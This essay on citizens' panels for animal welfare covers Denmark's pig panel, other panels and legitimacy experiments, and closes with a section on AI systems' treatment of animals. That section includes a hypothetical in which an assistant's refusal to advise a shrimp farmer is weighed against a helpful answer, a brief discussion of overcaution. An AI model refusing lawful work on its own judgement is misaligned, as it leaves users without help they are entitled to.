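| June 2026 | The new government promises more space for pigs and an end to routine tail docking and "extreme" breeding |
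| 2 September 2026 | The panel presents its recommendations |
| Late September 2026 | The government moves to ban new and expanded conventional pig farms, and publishes a plan for stricter inspections |
| Early 2027 | A negotiating body on the future of pig farming begins six months of work |

The government made its most important promises three months before the panel reported, and producers were already attacking them by 2 June. Jesper Madsen, whose farms in western Jutland have about 2,500 sows, predicted a "total shutdown" and suggested that farmers can't control whether a sow carries more than 12 foetuses (Krøll, 2026, *Griseproducent raser mod regeringsgrundlaget*).

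The September measures are harder to explain, because they followed the panel's report by only a few weeks. The ban on new and expanded conventional farms, which Sandin (2026) reported in *Danmark inför ”svinestop”*, fits the panel's wish for fewer pigs. Jyllands-Posten's *Ny styrelse etableres, og antallet af kontroller skrues op* (2026) describes an emergency plan, presented on 29 September, for a new agency and more animal welfare inspections. The panel had also asked for more inspections. But the government had already promised in June to restructure the whole sector, ministers rarely design a new agency in four weeks, and the undercover investigations had given them a reason to tighten inspections long before September. The panel may have encouraged the government to act, but the election is enough to explain its actions.

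The election may also have influenced the panel. Its members met while politicians and journalists were arguing about pigs every week, so some members may have based their conclusions on the news. Separating the effect of deliberation from that of the campaign would require comparing the members' opinions before and after with those of similar people who didn't take part.

Denmark is therefore weak evidence that panels protect animals when electoral politics fails to. The Danish case fits Cristina Lafont's view at least as well, since campaigners spent years persuading the public and the parties then competed for its votes. The panel did go further than the government, though, above all on exports and the number of pigs, and it added figures to promises that had lacked them.

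These differences offer a way to detect the panel's influence later. Nobody will be able to tell whether the panel helped if Denmark adopts rules on tail docking. Its influence will be much more plausible if Denmark requires 1.3 square metres indoors by 2040 or takes away repeat offenders' right to keep animals.

### A duty to answer

The government doesn't have to carry out any of the recommendations. The ministry has promised to discuss them with the parties to the 2024 agreement, and the Danish Animal Ethics Council and the responsible authority are to assess them. The ministry should tell the members within six months what has happened to their proposals, and a further review is due after two years.

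The recommendations will also go to the new negotiating body, the *grisefirepart*. Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd's press release *Tre eksperter skal klæde grisefireparten på* (2026) says that the body starts work in the new year and has six months to find joint solutions. The negotiators will therefore be less than halfway through when the ministry's answer to the panel is due in early March 2027. Unless they finish early, the ministry can say little more in its first answer than that talks are continuing.

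The negotiators' aim also differs from the panel's. The ministry wants them to improve animal welfare while securing a "strong and sustainable" pig industry, whereas the panel was prepared to see most of the industry disappear if it would not change. Birch's procedure sends a panel's advice straight to elected representatives, but in Denmark the advice must first go through a negotiation, and organised interests are usually much better at negotiating than a disbanded panel of 31 citizens.

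### The producers' objections

Jeppe Bloch Nielsen, who chairs the association Danske Svineproducenter, complained that the panel had never visited a pig farm. Wolfenberg (2026), in *Svineformand kritiserer borgerpanel*, reports that the association had offered to pay for a visit to the chairman's own farm. The complaint is reasonable, because members judging how much space a pig needs would have learned something from standing in a barn. But a tour of one farm, chosen and paid for by the industry, would have given them a flattering picture. The organisers could have arranged visits to several farms of different kinds, perhaps with little notice.

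Nielsen also argued that Denmark cannot stop exporting live pigs, because EU rules guarantee the free movement of goods. Case law supports him. In 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain could not block exports of calves to countries that still used veal crates, since EU legislation already covered the welfare of calves. Britain banned most live exports for slaughter and fattening only in 2024, after leaving the EU. Denmark could still reduce exports indirectly by limiting how many pigs its farms may produce, or it could press for a change in EU law. Under Birch's first test, lawyers would have explained this to the members before they discussed the measure, and the members might then have recommended something the government was free to do.

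The third objection, raised by politicians as well as farmers, was about cost. Lars Aagaard of the Moderates, who chairs the parliamentary committee, called some of the proposals "pretty radical and categorical" and said they lacked an assessment of what they would cost. H.C. Gæmelke, who heads the pig section of Landbrug & Fødevarer, said that better welfare has to make economic sense. Bjørn Bedsted of Democracy X replied that the members had considered the consequences of their proposals and had not written a "wish list".

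Both sides may be right. The panel accepted, in general terms, that its plan would mean more expensive meat, lower production and possibly a smaller share of the market. But accepting that meat will cost more is different from accepting a particular price rise, or the closure of a particular number of farms. The government did not appoint experts to estimate such figures until October, after the panel had reported. The group consists of an economist, the head of the national statistics office and Lene Juul Pedersen, one of the three academics who had accompanied the panel. It will describe the effects of different measures on business, employment and animal welfare, which is much of what Birch wants citizens to hear before they judge whether a burden is reasonably necessary.

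The timing also affected who sat on the panel. The 33,300 jobs linked to pigs amount to roughly 0.7 per cent of Danish adults, so a random group of 31 has about an 80 per cent chance of including nobody with such a job. Pig farmers spoke to the panel as witnesses but did not deliberate or vote as members. Birch designed co-option for this kind of problem, and here it would have helped the farmers as much as the pigs. With one farmer or slaughterhouse worker at each table, the panel might still have voted for radical change, and the industry would have found the result harder to dismiss.

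### How far Denmark tests Birch's procedure

Denmark's panel had about a fifth as many members as Birch recommends, and it didn't use his PARC tests. It also skipped the first half of the hybrid procedure, in which experts say whether an animal is a sentience candidate, because Danish law already treats pigs as animals that can suffer. The members had to weigh a well-understood harm against people's livelihoods. A panel on insect farms would have to make that trade-off knowing that the animals may feel nothing, and the Danish result doesn't show how much weight people would give to a harm that is only possible.

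Pigs are still a demanding test in another respect, because pork is central to Danish cooking and the country's rural economy. If random groups of meat-eaters always defended cheap meat, the Danish group should have done so.

Most of the burden of the Danish panel's proposals would fall on other people. Denmark exports most of its pigs, so foreign buyers and Danish farmers would bear much of the cost, and the panel's members would mainly pay more for their own pork. Referendums show the same pattern. Californians, for example, voted for rules that mostly affected farmers in other states. A stronger test would be whether a panel would give up something that nearly all its members enjoy when nobody else would be worse off.

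The panel's reasoning resembled Birch's in one way: it put reform before closure, reserving the 95 per cent cut for a conventional industry that refused to change. The members seem to have reached this position without using the PARC tests, which suggests that the order of Birch's questions is fairly natural.

Their export ban raises a problem that the fourth test, consistency, is meant to catch. If Danish farmers stopped supplying piglets, German and Polish farms might buy them from another country, where conditions could be worse. The ban would then move the suffering and perhaps increase it. Whether this would happen depends on other producers' prices and standards. A panel that wanted to help pigs in general, not only those in Denmark, would need experts to investigate this.

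### Genome editing in Britain

Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics held public dialogues on genome-edited farm animals in 2021 and 2022, while ministers were preparing to relax the rules for England. The organisers reported what participants thought and why, but participants didn't vote on a set of measures, as they would in a citizens' assembly.

Genome editing is a useful subject because it separates two ideas of what protecting an animal means. Scientists have edited pigs to resist PRRS, a virus that causes breathing trouble and miscarriages. The edit spares a pig a painful disease, so someone who considers only that pig should welcome it. But the virus spreads easily where farmers keep many pigs close together, and resistance might make it profitable to crowd them further.

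Birch recalls that participants noticed this second effect. Their attitude was protective but conditional. They didn't reject the technology altogether, and were more willing to accept edits that would improve an animal's health than edits that would only make it more productive.

The dialogues had no visible effect on the main decision. Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023, and it covers farm animals as well as plants. However, ministers had to make further regulations before anyone could sell the animals.

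### Thirteen people in Norway

In June 2023 the GoodAnimal research project brought together residents of six municipalities in central Norway for a weekend to ask them how to achieve the best possible animal welfare in agriculture (Ruralis, *Citizens’ recommendations on how to improve animal welfare*, 2024). The researchers thought the public debate was loud and polarised while most Norwegians only listened to it, and they wanted to know what such people would think once they were informed.

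The panel, which met in Trondheim, was hard to recruit. Ruralis (2024) reports that the organisers invited 5,000 people, of whom about 100 were willing to come. They chose 24, of whom 16 attended at first and 13 later. The views of 13 people who chose to spend a summer weekend discussing livestock are weak evidence of Norwegian opinion.

The programme also shows how easily chance can upset the balance of a small panel. Before the members discussed regulation, inspections and labelling, they heard from a vet at Animalia, the meat industry's research centre, a farmer on the board of Nortura, a farmer-owned meat company, and a sociologist from the project. The animal rights organisation NOAH was supposed to give a talk, but its speaker was ill, which left no speaker to argue that the industry should shrink or close.

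The members wrote their own principles for animal welfare and recommendations for improving it, but the organisers had asked about the best possible welfare *in agriculture*. A member who thought people should stop farming animals, or who thought Norwegian animals were already treated well enough, would have had to challenge the question before answering it.

### Panels with weaker results

Panels have been more cautious when animals were only part of the subject. In 2023 Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, convened a 160-member citizens' assembly on nutrition and asked it where food is a private matter and where the state should act. The assembly made nine recommendations in early 2024, the first of which was free school lunches for every child. Lower on the list, it called for compulsory state labels that would cover animal welfare, and a levy on animal products to pay for better conditions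 on farms. It set no target for reducing the number of animals.

The German panel still favoured animals, since its members were willing to pay more for meat. But most of them seem to have wanted to improve animal farming and help shoppers choose, whereas the Danes wanted to shrink the industry. The levy had not become law when the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024.

Climate Assembly UK considered farming as a source of greenhouse gases and recommended that people eat 20 to 40 per cent less meat and dairy by choice, with the help of information and better alternatives. Participants in the public dialogues for England's 2021 National Food Strategy strongly disliked the idea of a meat tax. The Germans supported a levy whose proceeds would go to the animals, so the English participants may have objected to a tax that would punish people for eating meat. Any benefit to animals from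 these climate policies would be incidental. Switching from beef to chicken reduces emissions but greatly increases the number of animals killed, because each chicken provides so little meat.

These results agree with Robert Garner's finding that real forums usually treat animal questions as matters of human concern. Panels seem to consider animals for their own sake only when they are asked a question about animals, and someone outside the panel chooses the question.

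In 2015 South Australia asked a citizens' jury of 35 residents how to reduce the number of unwanted dogs and cats. The jury recommended, among other things, that owners should have to sterilise their pets. In 2016 parliament passed a law requiring this for animals born from July 2018, with exemptions for breeders and some working dogs.

It is unclear whether compulsory sterilisation counts as protection. It prevents the birth of animals that shelters would otherwise kill, but it requires surgery on every dog and cat it covers. An advocate who cared most about suffering would probably support it, while one who believed animals have a right to their own bodies might not. It also benefits people, who have fewer strays to deal with. Australia's jury is therefore weaker evidence than the Danish panel of whether citizens will put animals first, even though the jury had a much clearer effect on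 the law.

### Who volunteers, and what the organisers ask

The table compares the five panels that ended in recommendations.

| Panel | Members | Subject | Main result for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2026 | 36 chosen, 31 regular | Animal welfare | Better conditions, far fewer pigs and no live exports |
| Central Norway, 2023 | 24 chosen, 13 at the end | Welfare in agriculture | Principles and proposals for better welfare |
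| Germany, 2023–24 | 160 | Food policy | Welfare labels and a levy on animal products |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | 108 | Climate policy | Less meat and dairy, by choice |
| South Australia, 2015 | 35 | Unwanted dogs and cats | Compulsory sterilisation |

None of these panels asked for less protection than animals already had, but the organisers gave them little opportunity to do so. They asked three of the five panels how to solve a problem that animals face, which invites proposals to do more for them. If they had asked how Danish pig farming could survive foreign competition, a panel with the same members and witnesses might have recommended cheaper barns.

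There is also reason to suspect that people who like animals are more willing to join. In Denmark fewer than one in 20 of those invited expressed an interest. Suppose that 30 per cent of Danes care a great deal about farm animals, and that 10 per cent of them expressed an interest but only 2.7 per cent of everyone else did. The overall rate would be 4.9 per cent, the same as the actual rate. But people who care a great deal about farm animals would then make up 61 per cent of the volunteers, and a lottery that balanced only age, gender and region would not correct this. The assumed figures are invented, but the real ones could easily be similar.

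Self-selection of this size could turn a minority view into a majority on the panel, but it could not by itself produce 97 per cent approval. About 12 of the 31 regular members would still have come from the less concerned group, and nearly all of them must have agreed with the rest. They either changed their minds or went along because of the evidence, the conversation, the election campaign or the wish to finish with a united report. Only the influence of the evidence or the conversation would support Birch's hope that an informed public would choose stronger precautions.

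Organisers can reduce the bias. When the Bundestag recruited its assembly on nutrition, it limited vegetarians and vegans to roughly their share of the population. It also had a larger pool to choose from, since more than a tenth of those invited had volunteered. Paying participants helps too, because people with no strong feelings about animals have little other reason to give up two weekends.

The effect of the question's wording is easier to measure. A government could recruit two panels from the same pool of volunteers, give them the same evidence, and ask one how to improve the lives of farmed insects and the other how the country should regulate a new source of protein. If both recommended similar precautions, the wording would matter less than critics suspect. If only the first panel recommended protecting the insects, whoever wrote the question would have more influence than the citizens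 over how the insects are treated.

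## Do people outside a panel accept its decisions?

Denmark's panel agreed almost unanimously about pigs, but the pig producers attacked its report. Their reaction matters in practice because farmers and cooks are probably more likely to evade a rule they think was unfairly imposed on them, and to press a later government to repeal it. It doesn't settle whether the panel had the right to advise the government. Political scientists often study perceived legitimacy with survey experiments, in which people read about a decision, usually an invented one, and rate it. The researchers vary the procedure that led to the decision.

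### What a panel adds

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay every adult €200 a week in place of most welfare benefits. Each respondent then read that the decision had gone against them. The study focused on the losing side because people who get what they want tend to accept any procedure. A third of the respondents read about a decision made without a citizens' panel. Another third read that a panel had also opposed their view, and the rest read that a panel had supported their view, but the decision still went the other way. Parliament made the final decision in half of the stories, and voters made it by referendum in the other half.

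A fishmonger who has to buy a stunner because parliament followed a panel's recommendation would be in the second group. When parliament decided alone, losers rated the procedure 4.7 out of 10 for fairness. When parliament followed a panel, they rated it 5.9, and their willingness to accept the decision rose from 5.5 to 6.3. A referendum without a panel scored higher still, at 6.3 for fairness and 6.8 for acceptance, which fits Lafont's argument about deference. A country can't hold a referendum on every method of killing crabs, so the panel's gain over parliament alone is the more useful figure. That gain came mainly from people who distrust politicians.

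Advice from experts may make a policy seem more legitimate than advice from citizens does. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice across 42 policy issues, in an experiment with 2,376 people. Decisions seemed more legitimate with advice from an assembly than with no outside advice, but experts and written consultations helped more. Only opinion polling made decisions seem less legitimate. Advice improved people's view of parliamentary decisions but not of referendums.

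This weakens one practical argument for the hybrid procedure, that citizens could win public acceptance for animal welfare rules where scientists can't. It doesn't affect Birch's main argument, which is about who has the right to weigh values. Ranking the sources separately also doesn't show how people would react to a procedure that uses both experts and citizens.

Explaining how carefully organisers chose and briefed a panel's members may not persuade other people to accept its decisions. In Graham's experiment, emphasising deliberation, representativeness or both made no noticeable difference. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, got a similar result with a real panel, a jury of 33 people that advised Finland's environment ministry on climate policy in 2021. They gave different descriptions of the jury to a sample of 2,992 people. Overall trust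 didn't rise when they added that university researchers ran the jury, that its members resembled the population or that the members had questioned experts. It did rise when people read one of the jury's recommendations and the reasons for it.

This effect looks small, although Himmelroos and colleagues call it very large. Average trust was about 5.6 out of 10 among people who read the recommendation and 5.2 among those who didn't. All the differences in wording together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in trust.

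### People judge a procedure by its result

The Finnish recommendation was also easy to like. The jury wanted to make climate-friendly food cheaper through incentives and lower taxes, and opposed artificially raising the price of any other food. It also wanted to encourage people to eat fish, game and reindeer. The experiment can't show whether readers trusted the jury more because it gave good reasons or because it offered them cheaper food and no new taxes.

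In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland five pairs of imaginary panels and asked which panel in each pair they preferred. People were more likely to choose a panel whose conclusion matched their own opinion.

People can also think a decision is legitimate without accepting it. Graham found that advice improved views of a decision's legitimacy most among the losers, but didn't make them more willing to accept the outcome. A restaurant owner could agree that a panel had been fair and still lobby against the rule it recommended.

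### Who sits on the panel

*Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) reports a second Irish experiment on the same basic income, which tested what happens when a panel doesn't resemble the country. The 1,308 respondents were again all on the losing side, and parliament always followed the panel. A panel that closely mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The gain fell by roughly half when the panel had 5 percentage points too many people who had initially disagreed with the respondent, and it disappeared at 20 points. Having too many university graduates also reduced the gain, but by less.

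This could be a serious problem for panels on animals, which may attract too many volunteers who already care about animals. If a farmers' union could prove that such people were over-represented by 20 points, the panel might not make opponents any more willing to accept its proposals. Organisers can reduce the risk by balancing members' attitudes, as the Bundestag did with vegetarians, but Germann reports that they rarely do.

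Giving votes to advocates for animals could cause the same problem. On a closely divided panel of 150, 15 advocates' votes would raise support for a measure by about 5 percentage points, as large a shift as the bias that halved the gain in Ireland. People may be more tolerant of members the panel openly invites, but the risk is another reason to let advocates speak without voting.

### When the government ignores the advice

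A government may not like the advice it gets from a citizens' panel. In Van Dijk and Lefevere's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2022), 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, read mock newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, the government decided alone. In others, it convened 50 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended two measures, and it then adopted both, one or neither.

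The table compares the results with those of the first Irish experiment. Each figure is the change from a decision made without a panel. The Irish scale runs from 0 to 10 and the Flemish one from 1 to 7.

| What happened to the advice | Ireland: fairness | Ireland: acceptance | Flanders: fairness | Flanders: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | +0.96 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) | −0.64 | −0.53 |

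Following the panel's advice raised perceived fairness by about a tenth of the scale in both Ireland and Flanders. Rejecting it did no harm in Ireland, regardless of whether parliament or the voters rejected it. But in Flanders, rejection left the government worse off than if it had never asked for advice, and trust in the government fell by about a quarter of a point. Even adopting one of the two measures seemed to reduce support somewhat, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

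One possible explanation is that the Flemish government may have looked insincere when it overruled the panel it had set up. People on the losing side in Ireland at least learned that a group of citizens had agreed with them. The samples also differed, since the Flemish one had too many older, educated men. Neither study is a good basis for predicting the size of the damage, but both suggest that a government gains most from a panel when it follows the panel's recommendations.

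Governments often don't carry out all of a panel's recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a review of 55 panels by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Governments carried out all the recommendations for about four in ten panels, some for five in ten, and none for one in ten.

### Biodiversity in Ireland, climate in France

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss had 99 members, who met for an opening day and five weekends between May 2022 and January 2023. Its terms of reference specified how its recommendations would reach parliament. A cross-party committee examined all 159 and backed every one. In 2024 the government published a response that supported all but 10. This doesn't tell us how much Ireland has done for its wildlife, because supporting a recommendation is easier than paying for it.

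The assembly's chair, Ni Shuilleabhain, was a science communicator and broadcaster. Her *Reflections from the Chair* (2026) describes a role that continued after the members had finished, because the chair also represents the recommendations as they pass through the political system. She says the job had personal drawbacks. But the arrangement is clearly useful, because somebody has to keep asking ministers what became of the members' work after the members leave.

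In France, President Emmanuel Macron made a much bolder promise to the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020. He said their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. When they delivered 149 proposals, he immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. According to figures that Germann and colleagues cite, the government eventually rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed 37 per cent, leaving 10 per cent intact.

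One of the changes concerned meat. The members wanted every public canteen that offers a choice of dishes to include a vegetarian one each day. The climate law of 2021 required this of canteens run by the state but left it optional for local authorities, which run most school canteens. That year the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

The difference was only partly due to the Irish process. The French members had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent, and many of their proposals would have imposed costs on drivers, homeowners or airlines. Many of the Irish assembly's proposals were for better funding and enforcement of existing law, which is easier to support in principle. Macron's promise was still a mistake, because no president can guarantee what parliament will do with a bill. The Irish government had promised the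 assembly a hearing, which it could provide.

This kind of disappointment is common. Pfeffer (2026) reports in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* that climate assemblies can lead to more ambitious policy but have rarely done so.

### Advice and binding decisions

If governments so often ignore panels, one solution would be to let panels make the rules themselves. The experiments on fairness and acceptance can't show how the losing side would react to that, because in all of them someone other than a panel made the final decision. The best evidence comes from the imaginary panels that Goldberg and colleagues showed to people in three countries. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose a panel that mixed citizens with politicians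 than one made up only of citizens. They also preferred large panels and clear majorities.

These differences are modest, and they concern which panel people would prefer, not whether they would obey its decisions. People who had taken part in a panel, or who trusted other citizens to make political decisions, objected less to binding powers, but even they didn't favour them.

Together with the Flemish results, this suggests that people want panels only to advise, but also want governments to take the advice. Birch's arrangement, in which politicians may refuse, could satisfy both wishes if refusals are rare. Van Dijk and Lefevere recommend that other researchers investigate whether people forgive a refusal when ministers explain it well.

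A referendum would take the final choice away from ministers, and Goldberg and colleagues found that people liked advice followed by a referendum about as much as advice to officials. But voters may disagree with the panel. Policy Exchange's *Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025), a critical report from a British think tank, concludes that assemblies are poor predictors of the popular votes that follow them. Deliberation is meant to change minds, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But even if 97 per cent of a panel approves a measure, a minister shouldn't assume that most voters would.

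### When the beneficiaries are animals

All these studies measure only what humans think. If a panel recommends more space for hens, the hens can't praise the decision, as patients could if it recommended a new treatment for them, but the farmers who have to build larger sheds can object. People who care about hens will be pleased, and would count as winners in the experiments. But few of them gain as much from the decision as a farmer may lose, so they have less reason to keep defending it than farmers have to oppose it.

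Perceived legitimacy is therefore a poor test of whether a precaution for animals is right. A panel that required nothing of farmers would meet little resistance from them, even if the animals fared badly. The experiments are more useful for working out how to introduce a precaution once there are good reasons for it.

Governments may also face less public disapproval for ignoring advice about animals. The Flemish respondents penalised a government for rejecting advice about transport, which affects their daily lives, but they might have minded less if the advice had been about crabs. To protect a panel on crabs from being ignored, a government could copy the Irish arrangement and commit in advance to a route through parliament, with a chair to follow up the recommendations. It could add a deadline for answering each one.

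It would also have to deal with the costs. People on the losing side in these experiments only failed to get the policy they wanted, and most of the decisions were hypothetical. A fishmonger who has to buy a stunner loses money, and a grant towards the machine might do more to make him accept the decision than any improvement in how organisers run the lottery.

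## Could citizens' panels legitimise rules on how AI systems treat animals?

When a cook asks an AI assistant how to kill a lobster, the answer depends largely on decisions that a private company made while training it. The assistant might suggest boiling water or a knife, and might or might not mention that lobsters may suffer. Unlike a fishmonger who has to buy a stunner, the cook does not know which rule shaped the answer and cannot complain about it to a member of parliament.

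How AI systems should treat animals is a different question from what people owe to AI systems that may be sentient. Birch's proposals about AI all concern the possibility of sentient systems, and he doesn't propose citizens' panels on the first question. The idea that his procedure could be applied to it is an inference from what he says about governments and private organisations.

### Who writes the rules now

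AI systems affect animals through the advice they give and, increasingly, through what they do. An agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, can order a restaurant's lobsters as well as suggest a recipe. A developer could address this with a clause in its specification, the document that describes how its models should behave. It could also limit a particular kind of help, for example by forbidding its models to design octopus farms. Parliaments could require developers to test how their models affect animals, or hold businesses responsible for what their agents buy.

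AI developers currently write their own specifications. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes the interests of non-human beings among the many things a model should weigh when a request could cause harm. Such a clause leaves the model to decide how much a shrimp's welfare counts against a farmer's income. Businesses that build products on a model then add their own instructions.

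Public authorities have said little on the subject. The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

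Companies that sign the code must list the "systemic" risks that their models might create. The code's examples include "non-human welfare", the environment and democratic processes. However, non-human welfare is not one of the four risks that the code specifies for every signatory. Those concern weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A risk also counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bad advice to a shrimp farmer would probably fail that test, since a much weaker model could give it. Campaigners can therefore quote the code's mention of non-human welfare to companies, but the code sets no standard for how a model should treat an animal.

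### A travel agent that books bullfights

Tests suggest that models do little for animals unless someone tells them to. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on booking tourist attractions. In one scenario, a user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and didn't mention animals. The model could search a list of seven options, including a bullfight and a flamenco show, and buy tickets for one.

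Across the 13 scenarios, a model choosing at random would have avoided harmful attractions 65 per cent of the time. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so 19 per cent of the time. The researchers deliberately made a harmful attraction the closest match to each request, so a model that simply looked for the best match would score below chance without any preference for cruelty. The scores therefore look worse than they are, but they do show that concern for animals rarely outweighed a good match.

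The researchers then changed the instructions so that the models worked for a travel company that favoured trips good for "the people, animals, and places" they touched. Nobody told the models which attractions to avoid, but their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94 per cent. So the models could recognise the problem, and whoever wrote the instructions strongly influenced whether they acted on it.

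The test included only mammals and birds, so it provides no evidence about crabs, fish or insects. People's views on those animals are less settled, and a panel might be more useful there. Other researchers are testing different choices. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, measures whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals.

### How indifference could get into a model

The results also varied greatly between activities. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand far more often than camel rides in Morocco. Brazilek and colleagues compared the scores with how much attention animal welfare received in web searches, news articles and Wikipedia pages about each activity. The models tended to do better where it received more attention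 (a rank correlation of 0.58). One would expect this if models pick up both the public's concerns and its blind spots from their training data, but the study covered only 13 activities, and the researchers couldn't inspect that data.

Training on people's preferences could make the blind spots worse. In a common method, evaluators compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A scoring model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that score well. The following calculation illustrates what can happen to a minority view.

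Suppose a farmer asks how to keep more shrimps in a pond. Answer A explains how, while answer B also warns that crowding may make the animals suffer. If 80 per cent of evaluators prefer A, the usual formula for turning choices into scores gives

score of A − score of B = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Developers normally limit how far this training can move the assistant from its earlier behaviour. Call the strength of that limit β, where a smaller β allows a bigger change. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer at the start, and training works perfectly, the odds of A against B become

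e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ β) = 4^(1 ÷ β)

With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the evaluators. With β = 0.2, they are 1,024 to 1. Farmers would then almost never see the warning, even though one evaluator in five wanted it. This can happen even if nobody involved dislikes shrimps, and the shrimps themselves can't take part in the evaluation. Real training involves many possible answers, and developers also use written principles, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

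Majorities sometimes protect animals, as California's votes on cages show. But people often vote for higher standards than they pay for in shops, and an evaluator judging whether an answer about pond management is helpful is more like a shopper choosing eggs than a voter choosing a standard for all farms. A citizens' panel could directly consider which standard an assistant should follow, which is the main reason to think it might improve on ordinary preference data.

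### What companies have tried

In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the public, proposed principles for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals. According to Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded the principles and used them to train a research model. It later used one of the clauses, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to train a model that it released. The experiment therefore had a small effect on a real product, though not one that concerned animals.

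The participants voted online on short statements rather than spending days hearing evidence and deliberating, so the experiment was closer to an opinion poll than to Birch's panels. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have also experimented with public input.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power a company or government hands over in such exercises.

| Level | What the public process does | Who decides when to hold one |
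|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone | Not applicable |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets as it wishes | The company |
| L2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them in a way fixed beforehand | The company |
| L3 | Writes binding rules, as long as they are feasible | The company |
| L4 | Writes binding rules | A condition fixed beforehand, such as the release of a new model, triggers the process |
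| L5 | Writes binding rules and decides how such processes should work | The democratic system itself |

Collective Constitutional AI fits level L1 of the framework, because Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. A higher level is not always better. If a process is unrepresentative or its members are badly informed, giving it more power only commits the company to bad decisions. The framework therefore also covers whether participants deliberated, whether outsiders can understand the result, and whether the company can keep its promises.

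The scale measures power among humans. It defines a democratic process by a kind of equality among the participants, and animals don't participate. A company could reach L5 with a panel that never discussed animals. Anyone using the scale for rules about animals would have to add a separate requirement, such as an advocate for them on every panel.

### Panels run by private bodies

Birch wants governments to run panels but doesn't think other organisations should wait for them, since the wait could take decades. A university or a funding body could hold a panel to guide its own rules. He calls this a "non-ideal" version of the procedure and says it should still include open consultation on the list of options.

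He accepts an imagined panel only from people who lack the time or money for a real one, such as the head of a technology start-up setting rules for AI developers. He does not accept inconvenience as a reason. The leading AI developers spend billions on computing, so they could hardly claim to lack the money to bring 150 people together for six days.

These examples don't quite fit a large AI company. A university's rules mainly bind its own staff, who have some say in how it runs, whereas an AI company's internal rules determine what its assistant tells farmers and cooks around the world, who have no say in the company. A panel held only to guide a company's internal policy would therefore need more outside authority than Birch asks of a university's panel.

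### An illustration: the shrimp farmer's question

Suppose a developer convenes a panel of 150 people to decide how its assistant should respond to a shrimp farmer who wants advice on raising his stocking density from 100 to 150 shrimps per square metre. In a one-hectare pond, that would add half a million animals.

After open consultation, the list has four options:

- **Plain answer:** the assistant explains how to manage the higher density and says nothing about welfare.
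- **Answer with welfare advice:** it also explains how crowding may harm the shrimps, how to reduce the harm, and what scientists do and don't know about their sentience.
- **Answer up to a limit:** it helps only with densities that a recognised welfare code allows.
- **Refusal:** it won't help anyone raise the density of shrimps.

Experts would first report on sentience. Most farmed shrimps are penaeids, which Birch classes only as investigation priorities, so panel members would have to remember that there is much less evidence of sentience in these shrimps than in crabs.

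The panel would next apply the PARC tests, starting with permissibility in principle. None of the options violates an absolute human right, and a private company may usually decline to give advice. Some members might think it wrong for a company to withhold lawful information from an adult because it disapproves of his business. Others might object to the plain answer because they think a decent adviser would mention the animals. The panel would probably keep all four options for further discussion.

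Whether an answer is adequate depends on what farmers do after reading it. Crowding tends to lower the oxygen in the water, concentrate waste and spread disease, so good advice about these problems could help the shrimps even if the farmer raises the stocking density. Suppose 1,000 farmers ask, and 900 raise their densities after a plain answer, compared with 850 after an answer with welfare advice. If the assistant refuses, 880 raise them anyway on the advice of a feed salesman or a rival assistant, and many never learn how to keep enough oxygen in the water. On these invented figures, refusing would be worse for the shrimps than answering with welfare advice. A developer could collect real figures by comparing what farmers do after different answers, and the panel should insist on seeing them.

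A code of practice written under Birch's licensing scheme could set the limit for the option that includes one. Without such a code, the assistant would have to enforce a numerical limit that no expert body had justified.

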